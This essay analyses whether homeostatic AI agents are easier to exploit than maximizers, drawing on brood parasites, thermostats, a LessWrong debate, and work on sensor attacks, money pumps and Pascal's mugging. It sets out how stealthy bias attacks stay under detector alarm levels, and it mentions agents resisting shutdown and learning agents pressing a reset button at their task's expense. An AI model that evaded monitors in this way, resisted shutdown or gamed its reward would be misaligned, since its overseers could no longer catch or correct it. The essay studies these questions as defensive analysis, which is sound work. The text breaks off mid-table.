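# Are Homeostatic AI Agents Easier to Exploit than Maximizing Ones? Evidence from Cuckoos, Mimics and Parasites

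## The claim that homeostatic agents are easy to exploit

A reed warbler, a small European marsh bird, brings insects to its nest at a rate that depends on how hard the young in it beg. If a common cuckoo has laid an egg there, the cuckoo chick pushes the warbler's own eggs out and begs as hard as a full brood. The warbler keeps feeding the chick long after it has outgrown its foster parent. Critics of homeostatic AI agents, which work to bring a few quantities back to target and then stop, expect them to be inherently easy to exploit in a similar way, because an adversary can tamper with the quantities they regulate or the signals they read.

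A household thermostat shows the mechanism at its barest. It reads the air temperature, compares the reading with a target of, say, 20 °C, turns the heating on if the reading has dropped below 19 and off once it reaches 21, and then reads again. That cycle is a regulatory loop, and the target value or range is its setpoint. For an agent with several things to look after, it helps to have a number for how far off each of them is. That number is the drive, which is zero at the setpoint and grows with the distance from it. One simple version squares each distance and adds up the results, so that for quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, with setpoints s₁, s₂ and so on, the total drive is

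D = (x₁ − s₁)² + (x₂ − s₂)² + …

Because the gaps are squared, one large gap counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Two quantities that are each 3 units off target give a total of 18, while one that is 6 units off, with the other on target, gives 36. An excess also counts as much as a shortfall of the same size.

A homeostatic (or drive-satisfying) agent acts when a regulated quantity leaves its target range and stops when the quantity returns. The name comes from physiology, where homeostasis is the process by which the body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and similar quantities within livable limits. A maximizing agent chooses whatever it expects to yield the most of its goal, and it never has enough. A thermostat built to maximize warmth would never turn the heating off. The standard example in writing on AI risk is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined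 machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because one more is always better.

Exploitability is the agent's payoff against an honest counterpart minus its payoff under the worst attack an adversary could mount:

exploitability = V(honest counterpart) − V(worst attack)

Here V scores the outcome by the interests of whoever designed the agent, or by evolutionary success if the agent evolved by natural selection, rather than by the agent's own drives. The thermostat shows why. Suppose a landlord pays for the heating, and a tenant who likes it hot hangs a bag of ice over the sensor. The heating runs until the sensor reads 21°C, by which time the rest of the room is at 27°C. The reading is back in range and the drive is close to zero, so scoring by the drive would miss the loss to the landlord, who now pays €160 a month instead of €100. Exploitability is therefore at least €60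 a month, and perhaps more, since another tenant might find a more damaging attack. The attack cost is what the tenant spends on ice.

Decision theorists often define exploitation more narrowly. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales calls an agent exploitable if someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss of something valuable. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap to a drink it prefers. After three swaps, it has its original drink and three pence less. Bales sets out a well-known argument that we should expect sophisticated AI systems to behave like maximizers of expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). Its premises are that only agents that maximize expected utility are safe from such trades, and that sophisticated AI systems will probably be safe from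 them.

That argument does not apply to the warbler, which may have perfectly consistent preferences but is mistaken about whose chick is in the nest. The argument also doesn't rule out homeostatic agents. An agent that always picks the action with the lowest expected D is maximizing the expected value of −D, a utility with a maximum of zero, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of losing trades like the tea drinker's. Consistency protects either type of agent from sure-loss trades, but a consistent agent can still fall for a fake.

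### The case for homeostatic designs

The case for homeostatic agents mostly concerns the damage an agent does when it has no notion of enough. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) bases its alternative on biology. Organisms need food, water, rest and company all at once, and too much of any of them does harm, even to the purpose it was supposed to serve. An agent with several such needs can't neglect most of them to push one to an extreme, because the neglected drives grow faster and faster. If someone asks it for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100. If its other quantities are in range, it then sits idle instead of searching the universe for small improvements. Pihlakas also expects it to accept correction and shutdown more readily than a maximizer with a single goal, because shutdown threatens that goal.

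Pihlakas extends the idea to safety measures themselves. An AI with an unlimited concern for safety might spend every available resource on checking that it was safe, so checking too needs a point of diminishing returns. This is sensible, but if an agent stops checking at some point, a patient adversary can wait until it does. Pihlakas has some practical experience with homeostatic set-ups, having used them in workforce-planning software for about fifteen years, though workforce planning is not an especially hostile environment.

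One commenter objected that an AI with mild goals might build a second AI without mild goals and let it do the work. Pihlakas answered that homeostasis is one necessary property among several and that the first AI would be responsible for whatever the second did. The commenter then conceded that the design suits agents of roughly human-level intelligence, which leaves open whether it suits more capable ones.

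Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a rather different case in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They propose artificial agents whose sensors, limbs and even decision-making are parts of the environment and can wear out or be damaged. Some states are terminal, meaning that the agent can do nothing to leave them. Such an agent has to keep itself in working order, and they argue that over long periods it does this best by understanding its surroundings in depth and by keeping other agents capable too, since it depends on them. They hope that care for others will grow out of this shared predicament, so that a designer doesn't have to impose it. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down, but they think that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

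Two features of this proposal bear on exploitation. First, its agents also maximize empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. The distinction between homeostatic and maximizing agents, which is clear for a thermostat, is therefore less clear in one of the most developed proposals. The second, more worrying feature is that the agents would respond to one another's distress. Christov-Moore and colleagues base this on experiments in which agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not help it, and helped only once the partner's deviation from its setpoints entered their own drive. A parent bird that responds to the begging of whatever is in its nest has the same kind of coupling, and the cuckoo chick exploits it to get fed. If the distress signal is easy to fake, a parasite can exploit the mechanism that produces care.

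*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) also mentions homeostatic cost functions, alongside attempts to reverse-engineer the human brain's "cost functions" and install them, perhaps with changes, in AI.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The plainest statement of the claim about exploitation is in a thread on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. By mid-April 2025, a pseudonymous user, faul_sname, had written in *faul_sname's Shortform* that they had been puzzled for more than ten years about why agents should look more and more as if they single-mindedly pursue one top-level goal as they become more capable.

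faul_sname would much rather work with a homeostatic agent than a maximizer. A homeostatic agent might still betray a partner, but only when one of its drives called for it, and the partner could predict this. For example, a thirsty agent might turn on someone who stood between it and water. A paperclip maximizer might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner because it predicted a gain of 0.01% in paperclips at the end of time. Predicting when someone devoted to maximizing the number of sand crabs in North America will become dangerous would require knowing a great deal about sand crabs. Since allies are useful, faul_sname concluded, homeostatic agents should have a considerable advantage, and the future may well be full of them.

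When asked for examples, faul_sname offered a landlord and a governing party. The landlord rents out a flat to pay for food and status, and would presumably stop if he had enough of both. The party needs about half the votes and doesn't strain to win all of them. But faul_sname admitted that some corporations are an exception, because acquiring resources doesn't weaken their drive to acquire more.

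A critic replied that homeostatic agents are "easily exploitable" because an adversary can tamper with whatever they keep in balance, or with the signals they rely on, in ways the original design did not allow for. The critic thought such agents work well as tools under someone's full control but badly in a contest, such as keeping order or fighting a war. As attacks improve, defences have to improve too, and that takes harder optimization. The critic's example was a program that protects a person's social circle from propaganda bots, which befriend the person's friends, gossip with them and mislead them. A program with a few fixed triggers would not keep up. The critic admitted that a program that optimizes harder can also fail. If it takes the defence too far, the person it protects becomes as paranoid as a cult member, and a government with the same tool might get rid of its adversaries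 by creating a totalitarian society.

faul_sname accepted part of this. Once one of the feedback loops starts pushing the wrong way, that agent is finished. But a maximizer that plans with a model of the world is in the same position wherever the model is wrong, because another agent can find the gap and profit from it. One participant made the point by writing out the critic's sentence again with "unbounded consequentialist maximizers" in place of homeostatic agents. The critic's answer was that this describes maximizers with some limit that keeps them from taking the manipulation into account. A truly unbounded one would allow for it.

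The critic then strengthened the objection, arguing that homeostatic agents are distinctive because particular situations trigger particular behaviours. This lets a partner out-think them, but it also makes them fragile, because "you can enumerate their weaknesses." On this account, faul_sname's argument for trusting such agents and the critic's argument that they can be exploited rest on the same fact, and someone who knows when an agent will seek water can use the water to exploit it.

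This is the best point in the thread, but it is incomplete. Everyone knows that a cash machine pays out when someone inserts a valid card and types the right PIN, but this knowledge is of little use without the card and the PIN. To exploit a predictable agent, an adversary must know the trigger and be able to produce it using fewer resources than the response is worth. The critic argued for the first condition and largely assumed the second. Nobody in the thread offered a measurement of either.

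Because homeostatic agents are predictable, a maximizer could also imitate one. faul_sname doubted that a clever maximizer would find this worthwhile, given the work of figuring out which drives to display. Another commenter thought it would be easy where there were real homeostatic agents to copy, since the impostor would need to act differently only when a rare good opportunity arose. A third objection is that a homeostatic agent with any foresight is really a maximizer. Whether this is true depends on how the agent treats deviations that have not happened yet.

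### What "bounded" means

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unbounded", which meant different things in different comments. The participant who had rewritten the critic's sentence noticed this, and explained that they had taken the word to mean maximizing the expected value of something, rather than having no limits on reasoning.

A bounded objective is a goal whose value stops rising at some level. A thermostat has one, and so does an agent that wants 100 paperclips. Bounded rationality means that an agent has too little time, computing power or knowledge to consider everything that matters. The two vary independently. A program searching for one proof of a theorem has a bounded objective but may have enormous reasoning power. A crude algorithm that maximizes clicks on an advertisement has an unbounded objective but hardly any model of the world, and anyone who can generate false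 clicks can fool it.

Goals also differ in scope, which is how much of the world and the future they cover. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* lists "scope-unbounded" among the traits that people fear in utility maximizers. A scope-unbounded agent cares about the long-term future and works to shape the whole world to its goal at the expense of everything else. An agent could have an unbounded objective but a narrow scope, for example if it wanted as many paperclips as possible from one factory by Friday.

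Once these are separated, the critic's reply about the "truly unbounded" maximizer is much weaker, because it compares a homeostatic agent with ordinary reasoning to a maximizer with perfect reasoning, and the difference in reasoning accounts for all of the maximizer's advantage. A thermostat with perfect reasoning would also work out that there is ice on its sensor. Whether this helps the landlord depends on whether the setpoint applies to the temperature of the room or to the sensor's reading. If it applies to the room, the thermostat will discount the false reading. If it applies to the reading, no amount of intelligence will help, because the reading is at the setpoint, and a maximizer whose goal is a high reading has the same defect.

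The critic is still partly right. A maximizing agent has a reason to keep looking for fakes as long as it gains more from the search than it loses. A homeostatic agent of the simplest design has no reason to look once all its quantities are in range, so a bounded objective could weaken its defences even if it reasons well. This need not happen if the agent also regulates the accuracy of its information.

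### Four claims in one

"Homeostatic agents are easy to exploit" combines several claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

- Signals can be faked. An adversary can produce the reading without the condition that it normally indicates, or can shift the regulated quantity itself, for less than the attack brings in.
- Predictable responses can be enumerated. By watching the agent, or by knowing its design, an adversary can list the situations that trigger each behaviour and choose the most profitable. This would fail for an agent whose triggers vary between individuals, change with experience or depend on things that an outsider can't see.
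- The resulting loss is large. A tenant who overheats one flat has exploited a thermostat, but the landlord may prefer the occasional high bill to the price of a better sensor.
- Maximizers do better. Against the same adversary, an agent with no setpoint loses less.

A setpoint can limit the loss, since an agent tricked into feeding a stranger will stop when its reading returns to the target range. But that protection lasts only while the reading responds to what the agent does. If a tenant keeps replacing the ice on the thermostat, or a chick keeps begging however much it swallows, the reading stays outside the target range and the loss can grow to as much as the agent is able to give.

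Participants in the thread argued most about whether homeostatic agents are easier to exploit than maximizers, but they offered the least support for this claim. The other claims could all be equally true of both kinds of agent, in which case they would be a reason to worry about AI agents in general but not to prefer one design. A fair comparison has to give both agents the same sensors, the same computing power and an adversary with the same budget. Otherwise a maximizer may do better because it has better sensors.

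## Formal analysis of attacks on a homeostatic agent

An adversary facing a homeostatic agent can falsify the agent's readings, create a need and demand something in return for relieving it, or do harm too slight to trigger a response. In simple models of these attacks, how much the adversary can take before the setpoint prevents further losses depends on the attack.

### Faked readings

Suppose a sensor reports x + b when the true value is x. The agent works until the reading equals the setpoint s, so the true value settles at

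x = s − b

For the bag of ice on the thermostat, b was −6, which is why the room ended up 6 degrees too warm.

The shift is exactly b if the controller has integral action, which means that it adds up past errors and goes on adjusting for as long as any error remains. Lecture notes from Stanford University give the standard rule as

u(t) = k₁e(t) + k₂∫e(τ)dτ

where u is the effort, e is the gap between the setpoint and the reading, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The effort can settle only when e is zero, so the reading always ends up at the setpoint, true or not.

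A constant bias b has less effect on a cruder controller that responds only to the present gap. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) gives a general formula for the shift. If a room keeps nine tenths of its distance from the target at each step, and the controller corrects by four tenths of the gap it reads, the shift is −0.4b / (1 − 0.9 + 0.4), or −0.8b. The cruder controller is therefore a fifth less exploitable, but it is also worse at its job, because a cold spell will leave the room off target too.

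Faulty sensors can have the same effect without an adversary. An artificial pancreas reads a diabetic's blood sugar and doses insulin to keep it near a target. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, a sensor that reads much too high raises the risk of low blood sugar, and one that reads too low raises the risk of high blood sugar. Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017), in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, simulated 30 days of insulin treatment with models of 43 commercial meters. A meter's systematic bias moved the patients' long-term blood sugar in the opposite direction, as s − b predicts.

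Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) showed in *Trick or Heat?* that an outsider can deliberately falsify the reading that a temperature controller relies on. They interfered remotely with the skin-temperature sensor of an empty infant incubator and made it heat its cabin to 38.5 °C or cool it to 29 °C without setting off an alarm. One alarm went off when the skin reading differed from the preset temperature by more than 1 °C, but it used the same false reading as the heater. Another alarm used a separate sensor in the cabin and went off above 38.5 °C, which limited the heating. The incubator had no equivalent alarm for cold, so the cabin could cool until it was close to the temperature of the laboratory.

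A limit on effort also helps, but it caps only the hourly loss. If the landlord's heater can use at most €0.50 of energy an hour, no amount of ice can push the bill above €360 for a 30-day month, but the total keeps growing for as long as the ice is there. The setpoint doesn't end the attack either, because a room held at 27 °C keeps losing heat that the heater has to replace.

To notice a false reading, an agent can predict each reading from a model of the room and look at the difference, which engineers call the residual. But the agent also uses the residual to correct its model. Suppose that, in the same room, it corrects its estimate by four tenths of the residual at each step. When the bias first appears, the residual shifts by the full b. The estimate then drifts towards the false reading, and the residual's shift settles at 0.2b. Dong and Teixeira measure how visible an attack is by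 the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how different two probability distributions are. With normally distributed noise, this divergence grows with the square of the residual's shift, so the attack becomes 25 times less visible once the model has absorbed it. They design the correction step to expose the worst bias, meaning the least visible one that still does a given amount of damage. They prove that a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy readings, is already the best choice for the moment when the attack begins.

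An adversary can avoid that conspicuous first moment by adding the bias slowly. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes a test on a system of water tanks in which an adversary gradually corrupted one sensor signal and one control signal. A tank overflowed about 155 seconds after the attack began. The adversary then withdrew the bias, and the control loop returned the water level to its original setpoint, which removed most of the evidence. The residual stayed within its permitted limits throughout.

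### Induced needs

A true reading doesn't protect an agent if the adversary can move the quantity itself. How much the agent would pay for relief depends on how it values a change in its drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the reward of an action as the drop in drive that it brings about:

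r = D(now) − D(next)

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal, and more food than it needs is punishing. If the agent goes through a series of states with drives D₀, D₁ and D₂ and then returns to the first, its rewards are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₀) = 0

In a cycle of any length, every drive appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel. An agent therefore gains nothing overall by making itself hungry and then eating.

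The sum is zero only if the agent values future rewards as much as present ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1, a round trip that starts at the setpoint has a negative total, because the punishment arrives before the relief. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves that with or without such discounting, the total can never exceed the starting drive. In Metoyer's set-up, three needs begin at 0.5 each and the drive is the sum of their squares, so the cap is 0.75. This cap holds even for an agent with a button that resets all its needs, although learning agents given such a button pressed it at the expense of their task.

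This rules out one kind of exploitation, in which the agent keeps repeating a cycle for the reward. It doesn't stop an adversary from raising the agent's drive and then charging to lower it. Take a single need h with D = h² and a setpoint of 0. The adversary raises h to 0.6, perhaps by putting salt in the agent's water, and the agent receives a punishment of 0.36. The adversary then offers to bring h back to 0 for 5 coins. If the agent feels the loss of each coin as 0.02, it compares relief worth 0.36 with a loss of 0.10 and buys. It would have paid up to 17 coins, since refusing would not undo the punishment. The whole cycle leaves the agent 0.10 worse off, but it faces the same choice next time and will buy again. If it starts with 1,000 coins, it will run out after 200 purchases.

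The agent is closer to the victim of a protection racket than to the tea drinker, whose cycle of losing trades looks similar. The tea drinker agreed to every step, while the agent here agrees only to the purchase and has perfectly consistent preferences.

Suppose now that the agent regulates its coins as well, with a drive of 0.0002 times the square of the shortfall, and starts with exactly the number it wants. The first purchase raises the coin drive by only 0.0002 × 5² = 0.005. After n purchases, the next one raises it by

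0.0002 × [(5n + 5)² − (5n)²] = 0.005 × (2n + 1)

The 36th purchase adds 0.355 to the agent's discomfort at being short of coins, and the agent still buys. The 37th would add 0.365, which is more than the discomfort it would relieve, so the agent stops, 180 coins below its setpoint. The need for coins ends the buying, which the first need could not do alone. This supports Pihlakas's argument that an agent with several needs won't sacrifice all the others to one.

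The limit protects the agent less than it appears to. If the agent earns 20 coins, its shortfall drops to 160, and four more purchases bring it back to 180. Once the agent has reached the limit, the supplier therefore collects all its income. The supplier can also cut the price. At one coin per purchase, the agent keeps buying until it is 900 coins short, because each purchase adds less to the coin drive. At that price, the supplier makes a profit only if it can create the need for less than a coin. A supplier able to raise h to 1.2 instead of 0.6 could offer relief worth 1.44, and the agent would make 144 purchases at the original price.

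The adversary can also fake the relief of a need. Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal judges food by taste and smell before its body has absorbed anything, and they note that their argument that such behaviour is rational holds only while these estimates are right on average. Saccharin has no calories, yet animals work for it. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reproduce with their model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach.

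They model very tasty food by adding a constant bonus T to its reward. For a squared drive and a portion of size K, they show that the bonus has the same effect as a setpoint that is T/(2K) too high, or an internal reading that is T/(2K) too low. A bonus of 0.02 on portions of 0.1 therefore raises the effective setpoint by 0.1. In their simulations, an agent offered such food settled above its proper setpoint and ate more in total. An adversary who inflates the reward can thus get the same result as one who makes the agent's sensor read too low.

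### Known thresholds

If a shopkeeper investigates only when a week's stock count is more than ten items short, a thief who knows this can take ten a week. An agent that ignores small deviations, or raises an alarm only above a fixed threshold, gives an adversary the same opportunity. A lower threshold would reduce the theft but lead to more investigations of honest mistakes. Birds face a similar tradeoff with their acceptance threshold, which is how odd an egg must look before they throw it out.

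*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) analyses a defender who picks the alarm level at random at the start of each period. It assumes that the attacker knows the machine, the detector, the list of possible levels and the defender's costs, but not which level is in force. The attacker receives the full payoff if the attack stays under that level and nothing if it goes over.

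Suppose there are two levels, a strict one that lets the attacker do 1 unit of damage unnoticed and a lax one that allows 3. If the defender always uses the lax level, the attacker does 3 units of damage. If the defender uses it only a third of the time, the larger attack succeeds a third of the time and does 1 unit on average, the same as the small attack, which always works. Expected damage is then no higher than under the strict level, but the defender faces that level's false alarms only two thirds of the time.

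For more levels, Umsonst and colleagues derive the equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. They apply it to a simulated system of four water tanks with six levels. The strictest level causes a false alarm every 10 time steps on average, and the loosest causes one every million. The probabilities below assume the defender knows the attacker's aim.

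| Average time steps between false alarms | Probability that the defender picks the level | Probability that the attacker aims just under it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4748 |
| 1,000 | 0.1667 | 0.4857 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0364 |
| 100,000 | 0.0667 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3333 | 0.0002 |

The attacker chooses one of the two smallest remaining attacks about 96% of the time, even though the defender uses the laxest level a third of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is a third of what it would be if the laxest level were always in force. The defender never uses the strictest level because its false alarms would do more harm than the attacks it would prevent. Randomizing is worthwhile only if the added harm from false alarms in moving from the laxest level to the next is no greater than the expected damage from the largest attack. If attacks are rare or do little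 harm, the defender does better to stay at the laxest level and accept the loss.

This weakens the critic's argument about listing an agent's weaknesses. The attacker in this model has the list, including the probability of each alarm level, and still can't use it to get more. Only the alarm level is random, so the agent's partners can still predict what it needs. However, the result depends on the assumption that a detected attacker gets nothing, which Umsonst and colleagues admit mostly favours the defender. An attacker who could keep what it took before the alarm went off would take more risks.

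In laboratory experiments on attacks that stay under an alarm level, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, found that the damage came close to the theoretical worst case with one class of controllers. Controllers with integral action did better than the theory suggested. They slowed the attacker down, and an attacker without perfect knowledge of the controller's internal state could not stay hidden. Integral action therefore makes a hidden attack harder to carry out, although it also lets a constant bias shift the true value by its full amount. Detectors that use past readings as well as the latest one (detectors with internal dynamics) also reduced the damage. For the shopkeeper, this would mean keeping a running total of the missing stock instead of starting again each week.

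### Foresight as a remedy

The agent that buys relief from the salt supplier makes its mistake earlier, when it drinks the water. An agent that learns what comes before a need can act before the need arises, as animals do. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was significant on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days, as the rats learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. Keramati and Gutkin's model learns to do the same, because warming up in advance keeps the total deviation smaller.

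A homeostatic agent with this ability would foresee the supplier's whole cycle. Without discounting, it would lose 0.36 as its drive rises, regain 0.36 from the relief and lose 0.10 by paying the coins, so it would go to another well if the detour lost it less than 0.10. If there is no other well, foresight doesn't help it much.

The agent also has to care enough about the future to refuse. Suppose the supplier gives away a snack worth 0.05 that causes the induced need ten days later, and the relief and the bill come the day after that. If the agent discounts by 10% a day, the later loss counts for only about 0.04 now, so it takes the snack. If it discounts by 1% a day, the loss counts for about 0.09, so it refuses.

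Foresight also gives the adversary a new way to harm the agent, by imitating the warning that sets off its defence. On the ninth day of the rat experiment, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

A participant in the LessWrong thread objected that a homeostatic agent with foresight is really a maximizer. They asked faul_sname whether such agents would try to make themselves less likely to be moved out of balance in future, or to stay in balance longer. The participant argued that agents that do so are thinly disguised unbounded maximizers, and that agents that don't are probably not powerful, since power means steering distant parts of the world towards a target.

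Keramati and Gutkin's mathematics supports part of this. With a discount factor γ below 1, they show that

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

Because D₀ is fixed, maximizing the reward also minimizes the deviations. Like the agent that minimizes expected D, this agent is still a maximizer, but its reward has a ceiling. An agent can keep getting closer to that ceiling forever, so the ceiling is less reassuring than it sounds.

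Suppose an induced need causes a loss of 0.36 and has a 10% chance of occurring each day, and each layer of protection divides that chance by ten. The first layer reduces the expected daily loss by 0.0324, the second by 0.00324 and the third by 0.000324. If adding a layer causes a loss of 0.001 and the layer lasts a day, the agent adds two. If each layer lasts 1,000 days and the agent values all those days equally, it adds five. If adding layers causes no loss, it keeps adding them indefinitely. The drive is the same in all three cases, so a bounded objective doesn't by itself limit the agent's precautions.

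faul_sname replied that the agent need not minimize the risk. It could have a rule that when its model of the world predicts a reading outside the acceptable range, it acts until the prediction is back inside, and this would be only one drive among several. With a threshold of 1% a day, the agent in the example buys one layer and stops, even if the next one is free. faul_sname also asked what would push such an agent to raise one drive above all the rest. The participant answered that this was never the claim. A maximizer's goal can be as complicated as human happiness, and the danger is that the agent pursues it so hard that everything outside it becomes collateral damage. That is a fair description of an agent that minimizes risk, but it doesn't apply to one that stops at 1%.

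Pihlakas answered in a separate discussion that diminishing returns apply to a fortress around 100 paperclips just as they do to safety checks, so after a while the agent should stop building and attend to something else. Pihlakas added that an order for 100 paperclips doesn't require there to be 100 forever, since the customer may come and take them away. The second point is stronger because it shortens the period over which the agent has anything to guard, and in the example, lengthening that period raised the number of layers from two to five. Diminishing returns alone would not stop an agent with spare capacity and free materials from building the third layer, even though that layer is worth a hundredth of the first.

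Both replies therefore work only if the designer supplements the setpoint with either a level of risk at which the agent stops or a real cost for each precaution. faul_sname's version has a weakness, since an adversary can stay below the risk threshold. A supplier who keeps the chance of an induced need at 0.9% a day will succeed about three times a year and collect some 16 coins, compared with 1,825 a year from a rich agent that pays 5 coins every day. The agent's forecast also has to be accurate, because if the supplier can make a 10% risk look like 0.9%, the agent will take no precautions.

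## Formal analysis of attacks on a maximizing agent

Some attacks succeed only because a maximizer always prefers more. Bales sets out an argument that only expected-utility maximizers are safe from sure-loss trades, but the argument has a gap.

### Money pumps

The tea drinker's round of swaps is a money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent by giving it something it prefers at each step. The drinker prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and the pump works only because they treat each offer as the last. Suppose instead that the drinker has tea and knows that three offers are coming, at a penny each: cocoa for the tea, coffee for the cocoa and tea for the coffee. Accepting the coffee would lead to buying back the tea, which the drinker likes less than cocoa, so they stop at cocoa, having paid one penny for a drink they prefer to the one they had.

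Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that works even on someone with foresight. The seller first offers to go away for a penny. If the drinker refuses, the seller will offer a free swap of the tea for coffee and then leave. If the drinker refuses that too, the seller will offer a free swap of the tea for cocoa. The drinker works backwards. They would accept the cocoa at the end, so the middle offer is a choice between coffee and cocoa, and they would take the coffee. The first offer is then a choice between coffee and tea less a penny. They pay the penny, even though they could have kept the tea for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson raises the payment to more than a million dollars by stringing such offers together.

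The link to maximization is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximizing of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
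- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it makes no difference.

Gustafsson constructs pumps against agents that violate any of the first three, and something close to a pump against those that violate continuity.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that writers on AI safety have spent about fifteen years citing theorems that don't exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

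Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley says they instead have a preferential gap, and an agent with one can't be an expected-utility maximizer.

A homeostatic agent will have gaps in its preferences if its designer never sets an exchange rate between its drives. Suppose it is short of both water and firewood and has 20 litres of water. A trader offers a stack of firewood for the water, and then 19 litres of water for the firewood. If the agent can't compare water with firewood, it may accept both offers and end up a litre short. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it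 refuses the 19 litres because it has already given up 20. It didn't prefer the 19 litres to the firewood, so refusing them doesn't go against its preferences. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule and argues that breaking it wouldn't be irrational, because by the time the trader offers 19 litres, the 20 litres are gone and the agent has no preference between the remaining options. Without the rule, a more elaborate pump forces the agent to pay. Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but a designer only needs an agent that does follow the rule, and an agent can easily keep a list of what it has given up. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three conditions also assume completeness.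 A homeostatic agent with a good memory is therefore hardly more vulnerable to money pumps than a maximizer.

### Promises and threats

Suppose an agent has 1,000 coins and values each extra coin as much as the last. A stranger offers to return any stake 2,000-fold, and the agent thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the stranger will pay. The agent therefore expects two coins back for each one it stakes, so it hands over all 1,000. An agent that wants only 50 more coins would stake about 0.025 of a coin, since 0.025 × 2,000 = 50. If the stranger is a fraud, the maximizer loses 40,000 times as much. The stranger spends almost nothing on the attack, which requires only a promise.

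The maximizer could protect itself by trusting large promises less. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to repay him more. Pascal might see a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a tenfold return, but he refuses a 2,000-fold return because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. If every doubling of the promise at least halves Pascal's trust, no promise will be large enough to persuade him.

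The mugger then claims to have magical powers that would let him keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, whatever the mugger promises. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. An agent with an unbounded objective is vulnerable to this attack if its trust in the adversary stays above some positive level, however much the adversary promises.

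Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a version of the attack that doesn't need magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

A setpoint protects an agent from extravagant promises, but it may not protect it from extravagant threats, because the drive D has no upper limit. The agent that bought relief from the salt supplier felt the loss of each coin as 0.02. Suppose a mugger threatens to push one of its needs 10 million units off target, and the agent gives this a chance of one in a trillion. The threatened drive is 10 million squared, or 100 trillion, so the expected harm is 100 and the agent would pay up to 5,000 coins to avoid it. Squaring the gap makes the problem worse, because the agent would pay up to a hundred times as much to avoid a threat that is ten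 times larger and equally likely.

Capping the drive as well fixes this. With a maximum of 100, the expected harm from the same threat is one ten-billionth, so the agent ignores it. But an agent already at the cap has no reason to stop things from getting worse.

Another possible defence is to avoid gambles whose odds are unclear, but Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that doing so exposes an agent to money pumps under very general conditions.

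### Sure losses from unbounded utilities

Pascal might have come out ahead, but the philosopher Vann McGee devised a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though an agent with unbounded utility finds each one attractive. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. There are infinitely many bets, each with two conditions, and a bet is void if neither condition is met.

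| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes up | $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1 | $9 if tails first comes up on toss 2 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes up on toss 2 | $21 if tails first comes up on toss 3 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes up on toss 3 | $45 if tails first comes up on toss 4 |

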